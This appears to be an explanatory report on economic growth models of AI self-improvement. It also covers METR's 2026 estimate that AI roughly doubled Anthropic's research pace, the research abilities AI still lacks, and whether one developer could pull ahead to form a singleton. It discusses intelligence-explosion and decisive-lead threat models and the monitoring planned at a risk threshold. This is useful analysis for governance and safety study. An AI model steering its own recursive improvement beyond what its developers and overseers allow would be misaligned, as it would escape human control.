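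## Growth models that put the missing abilities into the equations, 2025 to 2026

The experiments with self-editing agents were too short to show whether the gains would continue. Several economists and AI researchers have instead studied the record of AI research as a whole to find out whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no increase in computing hardware or human researchers. Better software would then have to supply all the extra research that further progress requires.

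### The returns test

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied a simple test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI already does all AI research and asked how large *r* would be, where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can produce.

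Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If the researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the second takes about 8.5 months and the third 6, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third 48, so progress slows.

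The same result follows from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes the equation. If *A* measures the efficiency of AI, and AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware *C*, there are *CA* researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then

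*δC*^*λ* *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

which rises as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*. Since *r* equals *λ*/*β*, this means that *r* is above 1. Bostrom's equation also set effort against difficulty, but Jones's version is easier to compare with data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists Eth and Davidson's range for *r* as 1 to 4. Other researchers' central estimates include 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But most of the published ranges include values below 1, and researchers measured them while people were still doing the research.

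Ord adds that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the AIs become more numerous but not smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

The test also starts where Good's 1965 argument does, with a machine that can already do all the work of improving itself. It can therefore help us understand what happens after the bootstrapping step, but not how an AI gets that far.

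### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, dropped the assumption of full automation. In the usual growth models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objected that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides AI research into many tasks and requires some output from each.

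In this model, capability, written *α*, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing power on those tasks. If an AI starts to write better code with the same computing power, that counts as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call it a gain in capability.

Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *X* the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. Because the hardware is fixed, *X* can grow only through efficiency. Research output, *R*, then has two ceilings:

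*R* ≤ *L* + *X*,

*R* ≤ *L*/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

The first ceiling is the total supply of labour. If a company has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 2,000, it cannot do more than 3,000 researchers' worth of work, even if AI can do every task.

The second ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. The company's 1,000 people can then put all their time into the other 10 per cent, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much human work as before. How far output can rise depends on *σ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If *σ* is 0, the project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so its output can rise at most tenfold, however much AI labour it has. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, extra AI work on the automated tasks partly makes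 up for the limited human work on the rest, and the ceiling is about 370 times the original output.

Both ceilings rise as AI technology, *A*, improves. Tadepalli assumed that efficiency grows in proportion to *A*^*η* and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−*μ*). The first ceiling then rises roughly as *A*^*η* and the second as *A*^(*μ*/(1 − *σ*)). In the long run, research output can grow only as fast as the slower of the two. It also has to outgrow the rising difficulty of new ideas, so Jones's equation gives a condition for each ceiling:

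efficiency returns: *r*_E = *λη*/*β* > 1,

capability returns: *r*_C = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1.

A software intelligence explosion requires both, and the lower of the two numbers determines how strongly progress speeds up or slows down.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI does enormous quantities of its own tasks, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do almost everything, but the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compared efficiency gains to population growth among the AI researchers. Capability gains alone are like teaching a fixed population new skills, which raises its output for a while but can't keep progress accelerating when ideas get harder to find.

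AI never masters every task in Tadepalli's model, and bootstrapping does not require it to. Its progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough, but a single ability that AI never acquired would eventually stop the acceleration. If choosing research directions made up 10 per cent of the tasks and AI never learned to do it, research output could rise at most 370-fold. With *σ* at 0, the limit would be tenfold, so the importance of a missing ability depends greatly on *σ*, which no one has measured well.

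### Putting numbers on the two conditions

No one can observe *A* directly, but Tadepalli showed that if past growth was steady, each condition becomes a ratio of growth rates. The rates below are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimated that the output of AI per unit of computing power grows at 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. The number of researchers grows at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore

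0.92/0.86 = 1.07,

which is barely above the threshold. If efficiency had grown at 0.85 a year instead, the ratio would be 0.99.

The figure of 0.92 combines four estimates that vary widely. The most relevant is a rate of 1.17, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. However, it draws on only a few models over a short period. The other three estimates concern the cost of training, and the lowest is 0.09. Used alone, the highest estimate would give efficiency returns of 1.36 and the lowest about 0.1.

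Capability is harder to measure, because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Better software accounts for about 46 per cent of this growth and more computing power for the rest.

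To turn the horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumed that the amount of work in long tasks falls off according to a power law with an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, so a human share of 10 per cent would fall to 4 per cent. The capability returns are

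(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

(These rounded inputs give 3.47.) On this estimate, doubling the total research done so far raises the human ceiling on research about elevenfold, but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient.

The capability estimate is uncertain because its exponent comes from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, and real AI research may contain a larger share of very long projects. A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that an experiment isn't worth running, but an AI that can complete a programming task that takes a person a day may still get this wrong.

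Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent and neither in 7 per cent. The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warned against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right.

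A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concluded that a regulator who wanted to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains first. In the baseline case, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough. But his 95 per cent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator would not know whether such a cut was unnecessary or much too small.

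The model also leaves out some possibilities that could matter as much as the uncertain inputs. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Tadepalli did not try to model fully automated research. The model includes computing power for running AI researchers, but none for training new models or testing ideas.

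### Whether computing power would hold progress back

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so extra researchers help little if they all have to wait for the same machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

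In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how serious this bottleneck is, using changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' pay. Companies should switch towards whichever has become cheaper if one can easily replace the other, but should hardly change the mix if research needs both in fixed proportions. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

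Much depends on how large an experiment has to be. If a useful test needs 1 per cent of a company's computing power, the company can run 100 at a time, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million to design them. If smaller tests are just as informative, it can run far more, and more efficient software would allow more still. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that researchers can already predict some results from very small models and might get better at it. Better predictions would reduce the need for large tests, but someone would still have to check occasionally that the predictions held at full size.

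Training could be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. As Tadepalli describes their results, changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. The 0.09 in the efficiency estimate comes from these results. If most better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, a company with fixed hardware will soon run out of uses for them.

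Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*capability* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it from 100 to a million adds nothing. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the hardware they had. History therefore can't settle how fast software would improve on fixed hardware, because the hardware has never stayed fixed for long.

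### A threshold of ability or of feedback

The thresholds in these models concern feedback, meaning how much each improvement helps produce the next. None of them contains a single level of ability below which AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. Better algorithms directly make further ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent through the direct effect and 0.5 per cent through more capable AI. The total of 0.8 per cent is less than the 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, so the growth rate falls. If the effect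 through more capable AI were 0.8 per cent, the total would be 1.1 per cent and growth would accelerate.

Full automation does not guarantee a total above 1. Even if an AI did every research task, each improvement might make the next one so much harder that it took longer to reach. The total could also pass 1 while people still did some of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated where AI stands now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They took the return to research to be about 1, and estimated that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, for the loop to sustain itself.

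Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, well below 15 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates.

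But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing, so their estimate is better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's central estimates, which are above the threshold, because his conditions concern the long run, when AI supplies most of the research labour. Early on, AI labour may be small next to the human workforce, so even a large percentage increase in it would add little to research. The feedback can therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later.

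Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, put the case against a threshold of ability most directly. He defined a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

*reproduction number* = (*potential gain* × *share that survives*)/*added difficulty*.

The potential gain is how much one step in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. The share that survives is the part of that gain that gets through testing, integration and training into the next system. Suppose a step could raise research productivity by 30 per cent, half of that survives, and the next step is 10 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 15 divided by 10, or 1.5, so improvements multiply. If the next step is 20 per cent harder, the number is 0.75 and improvements die out.

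Progress can look ordinary just after the reproduction number in Burtsev's model passes 1, as with Yudkowsky's multiplication factor. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1 if companies spend enough money and hire enough people, because extra spending speeds up research without changing the number. The number can fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out of good ideas, until a new approach provides more.

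Missing abilities still matter even if the threshold depends on feedback. In the STOP experiment, GPT-3.5 could propose sensible improvements but could not write them into a longer program without breaking it. In Burtsev's terms, there was potential gain, but very little of it survived. If a later model gains one such ability, the surviving share may jump, and the reproduction number could suddenly pass 1. The growth models mostly use smooth curves, so they would not predict such a jump. They show that the threshold does not have to be a particular level of intelligence, but one missing skill could still be keeping the feedback weak.

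### The time each round takes

Ord argued that the usual equations also leave out how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. If every round takes at least a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, so ability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds.

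The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose that AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, it needs only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proved that ability becomes infinite in finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds, however large their gains, shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite.

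Real generation times seem unlikely to shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Some scaffold improvements take only seconds, but Ord expects these to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. He thinks progress might instead speed up as machines take over from people, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

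Burtsev reached a similar conclusion about delays. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and half a year between an improvement and its effect on research, an extra gain can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research a company does. This is much slower than the overnight takeoff discussed in the early debate. But Ord points out that progress could be dangerous without an explosion, since research running steadily at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of work at today's pace into each year.

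His argument also implies that no measurement can prove whether growth will eventually become explosive, because that depends on returns at levels of ability that no one has reached. A measured return above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but the return could change later. Tadepalli's conditions give a definite answer only because he assumed that the exponents stay constant.

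### What the models imply about a lead

Most of these equations describe a single developer or the whole field rather than competing developers, but they suggest how a lead might grow. In the equation for fully automated research, the growth rate depends on the amount of hardware. Suppose two companies share nothing and start with equally good software, but one has twice as much hardware. If their researchers never duplicate work, the larger company reaches every level of efficiency in half the time. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling that takes the smaller company 12 months, the larger company's efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months, when the smaller company is only four times as efficient as it was at the start. A minimum generation time would keep efficiency finite, but the larger company could still be far ahead.

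A leader could also add to its hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They note that this loop can operate within a single company. It is slower than a software-only loop because making chips and building data centres takes time. It also requires the company to sell access to its AI, which may help its rivals.

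Several of these researchers expect an acceleration to widen gaps. Ord writes that it would increase a leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind, and Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Kokotajlo made much the same claims in 2019, and they depend on the same assumption that faster progress doesn't shorten the rival's lag. Chan and colleagues also allow that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. Either outcome is possible, since neither follows from the returns to research.

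Burtsev's model does include rivals. Laboratories that share improvements can together have a reproduction number above 1 even if each is below 1 on its own, just as the world's multiplication factor can be higher than a single company's. Sharing can therefore start an acceleration that no single project could sustain, and the project that made the first improvement would have no special claim to the results.

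He also compared three closed laboratories with three that shared most of their improvements. The gaps between the closed laboratories widened gradually, and the first of them took about six years to go from AGI to superintelligence. In the open group this took less than three years, even with 20 per cent less research effort. Burtsev chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts. But if he is right about the mechanism, secrecy could protect a project's lead and also slow the progress that makes the lead valuable. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring how much of each laboratory's progress comes from the others, which no one has yet done reliably.

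## What AI does in AI research in 2026, and what people still do

The growth models require a figure for how much AI already speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity, and thought the figure was too high. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate based on Anthropic's internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic progress and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how much code employees had merged into the company's software. It also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let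 it use Claude for free. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and on what employees said.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear right answer. AI had become a great help to the people who improve it, but METR reported that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

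### How METR measured the acceleration

Most of the published evidence consists of test scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models or method. In other analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on what METR assumed about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. That assumption matters because a rise from 80 to 90 per cent on a test is a larger gain if the remaining questions are much harder than the others. Brinsa writes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says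 that almost every version gave a result near two. Both statements can be true if few of the results were low, but the scores alone do not rule out the low results.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its earlier progress unusually slow, so that part of the later rise was catching up. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

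Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Anthropic produced Claude Mythos with a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. A company whose score normally rises by 10 points a year might gain 15 in the year of the jump and then go back to 10. A line fitted to its scores would make the rise in the yearly rate look permanent. After allowing for the jump, Ord estimated the acceleration at about 1.4.

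The best test of this objection is the models Anthropic trained after Mythos. It finished training three more between July and October 2026 without releasing them, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Their scores made a lasting change in the rate look more likely than a single jump. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump, and that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, three models from a few months are a small sample, and outsiders cannot test them.

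The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say when a conclusion depended on missing evidence, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

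Shlegeris may be right about METR's reasons, but his answer relies on evidence that critics can't examine. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it isn't decisive even for those who have seen it. In at least one partial outside check, Tadepalli looked at public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and, according to Rodriguez, came away convinced.

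### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. That fits METR's view, but timing is weak evidence when a company is also hiring and changing its methods.

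These figures allow a rough calculation for the bootstrapping step. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI adds 0.8 and Anthropic would progress at a rate of 1.2 without it. AI therefore provides 40 per cent of current progress (0.8 out of 2), less than the half that marks Bostrom's crossover. In terms of Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, AI multiplies the effect of everything else by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.4.

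The result changes a great deal within the range that METR considers plausible.

| New rate of progress (old rate = 1) | Rate without AI | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18 per cent |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40 per cent |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53 per cent |

If progress has tripled and 80 per cent of the increase is due to AI, Anthropic has just passed the crossover. But these shares measure how much progress the company would lose without its AI. It would probably lose nearly all of its progress without its researchers, because AI still works mainly as their assistant. When contributors depend on each other like this, no single figure describes how much each contributes.

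The acceleration surprised some of the people who study it. METR explained that diminishing returns made a marked acceleration unlikely unless some other input to research grew very fast. In Jones's equation, for example, a company that doubles its research effort once will speed up for a while and then slow down as ideas get harder to find. To sustain twice the old pace, it has to keep adding effort faster than before. AI labour could be the input that grew. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

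METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also gave reasons why its estimate of the acceleration, to twice the old rate, could be wrong. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, which would make the estimate too low. But Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and progress on other work may have been slower.

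Even this last point is uncertain, because test scores can understate progress as well as overstate it. METR observed that scores on mathematics tests had not risen much faster, although AI was by then helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, and those who get the most from a tool may be the most likely to respond.

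The polls could be accurate even if AI has only doubled the pace of progress. Suppose that 55 per cent of the time it takes to produce a better model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest goes on waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. A job that used to take 100 days would now take about 50, with 45 days for the unchanged part and about 5 for the part AI speeds up. If AI made that part 100 times as fast, the job would still take nearly 46 days.

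Some of the benefit of AI comes from work people would not have done without it. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues try far more ideas now that AI saves them the day or two of work each idea used to take. Another described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Such experiments may lead to discoveries no one would otherwise have made, even though they don't save time on existing work.

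The amount of code people merge is a more objective measure, though it also has problems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves from 2021 to 2023, and from 2023 they copied short pieces from chatbots. In 2025 they began using coding agents that could edit whole files. By 2026, agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

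From the eightfold increase in code, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under each of several standard economic models (Kwa, 2026). Research output can grow much less than the amount of code. Suppose, for example, that research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, such as ideas and analysis. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

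Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. If AI writes code that is twice as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a fourfold one, and output in the example only doubles. If the code is four times as long as necessary, output rises by about 40 per cent. The example also leaves out computing power, which limits how many of the new programs a company can run as full-sized experiments.

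### What AI does by itself

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness because language models are not yet reliable judges of research.

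The index can be consistent with METR's finding that AI can't make the most significant contributions alone, because AI's share of the work reveals little about how much each part matters. Claude could lead every routine test of a new model, for instance, while people made all the decisions about its design and training. Supervision can also mean anything from a glance at the final result to frequent corrections, which require very different abilities from the AI.

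OpenAI claims a similar level of ability for its systems. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can be very useful, but it cannot run a laboratory. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning.

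An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), gives a better idea of what the agents lack. It tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

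These are only two case studies, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. Human researchers also write many papers that experts reject. Still, the agents failed at a different point from GPT-3.5, which had reasonable ideas in the STOP experiment but could not carry them out. By 2026 the agents could carry out the work but had more trouble producing research that an expert considered worthwhile.

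### The abilities that people still supply

The gaps that laboratories and outside researchers report are mostly in judgement and independence.

| What AI still lacks | Who supplies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which problems are worth working on | Research leaders | People still set research priorities at OpenAI |
| Judging whether a finding is sound and worthwhile | Experienced researchers | The original researchers rejected both results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues |
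| Finishing long tasks reliably without help | The staff who supervise the agents | More than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed intervention |
| Making major advances in training alone | Researchers who use AI as an assistant | METR's interviews and Anthropic's internal records |

People taught AI to program largely by training it on problems with clear tests of success. Research judgement is harder to teach this way. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and no one learns what the rejected directions would have produced. However, a company's researchers reveal their judgement whenever they correct an agent or abandon an experiment, and the company could train later models on those decisions. Judgement that had come from outside the system would then gradually become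 part of it, as happened when Llama learned to check its work by training on a stronger model's examples.

Cheap experiments can also make up for some of the missing judgement. Suppose that one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an AI's. On average, the expert needs five attempts to find a good idea and the AI needs twenty. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a twelfth, its twenty attempts cost less than two of the expert's did. Poor judgement therefore matters little when experiments are small and their results are clear, but it is a serious obstacle when each attempt is a training run that takes months. METR found that AI could not yet make a major contribution to decisions about such runs on its own.

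AI may soon gain the remaining abilities. Anthropic researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" in several parts of the training process, early hints that AI might soon make important contributions without help. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

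This forecast assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work are no harder to automate than the first quarter. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the trend may slow. It could also speed up if one new ability, such as reliable judgement of results, let Claude take over many kinds of work at once. Even then, the work left to people would limit how much research could speed up, as in Tadepalli's model.

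### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. The threshold is based on the speed of research, so a company could cross it well before its AI could do research alone.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff because it had a small sample and vague answer options, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because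 of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using one of the private report's main indicators, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

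In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording was literally true if the figure was 1.97. But no one can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader would not have guessed from the wording that the company was so close to 2.

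Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of its report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said the same in a filing for its stock market listing, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic added that it was still evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

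Later estimates may be less reliable, because fewer of the test questions are still difficult for the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models from later in November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model answers 98 per cent of a test correctly, its successor can gain at most two percentage points, however much better it is. Unless researchers keep adding harder tasks, Anthropic's index could level off even if the company's models were improving faster than before.

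## Whether one developer is pulling away from the rest, 2025 to 2026

METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, but to form a singleton, a company would also have to outpace its rivals until they could no longer stop it. The leading companies have continued to score similarly on public tests. However, these tests don't cover the models that companies keep for internal use, which may be the most useful for AI research.

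### First place on Epoch's index

Epoch AI has identified which public model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each point since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

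Epoch counted models rather than companies, so one company can stay ahead even when first place changes often. o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months across the two models. Going by Epoch's scores, OpenAI also seems to have led from April 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Most of the changes in first place during those 14 months were newer OpenAI models replacing older ones.

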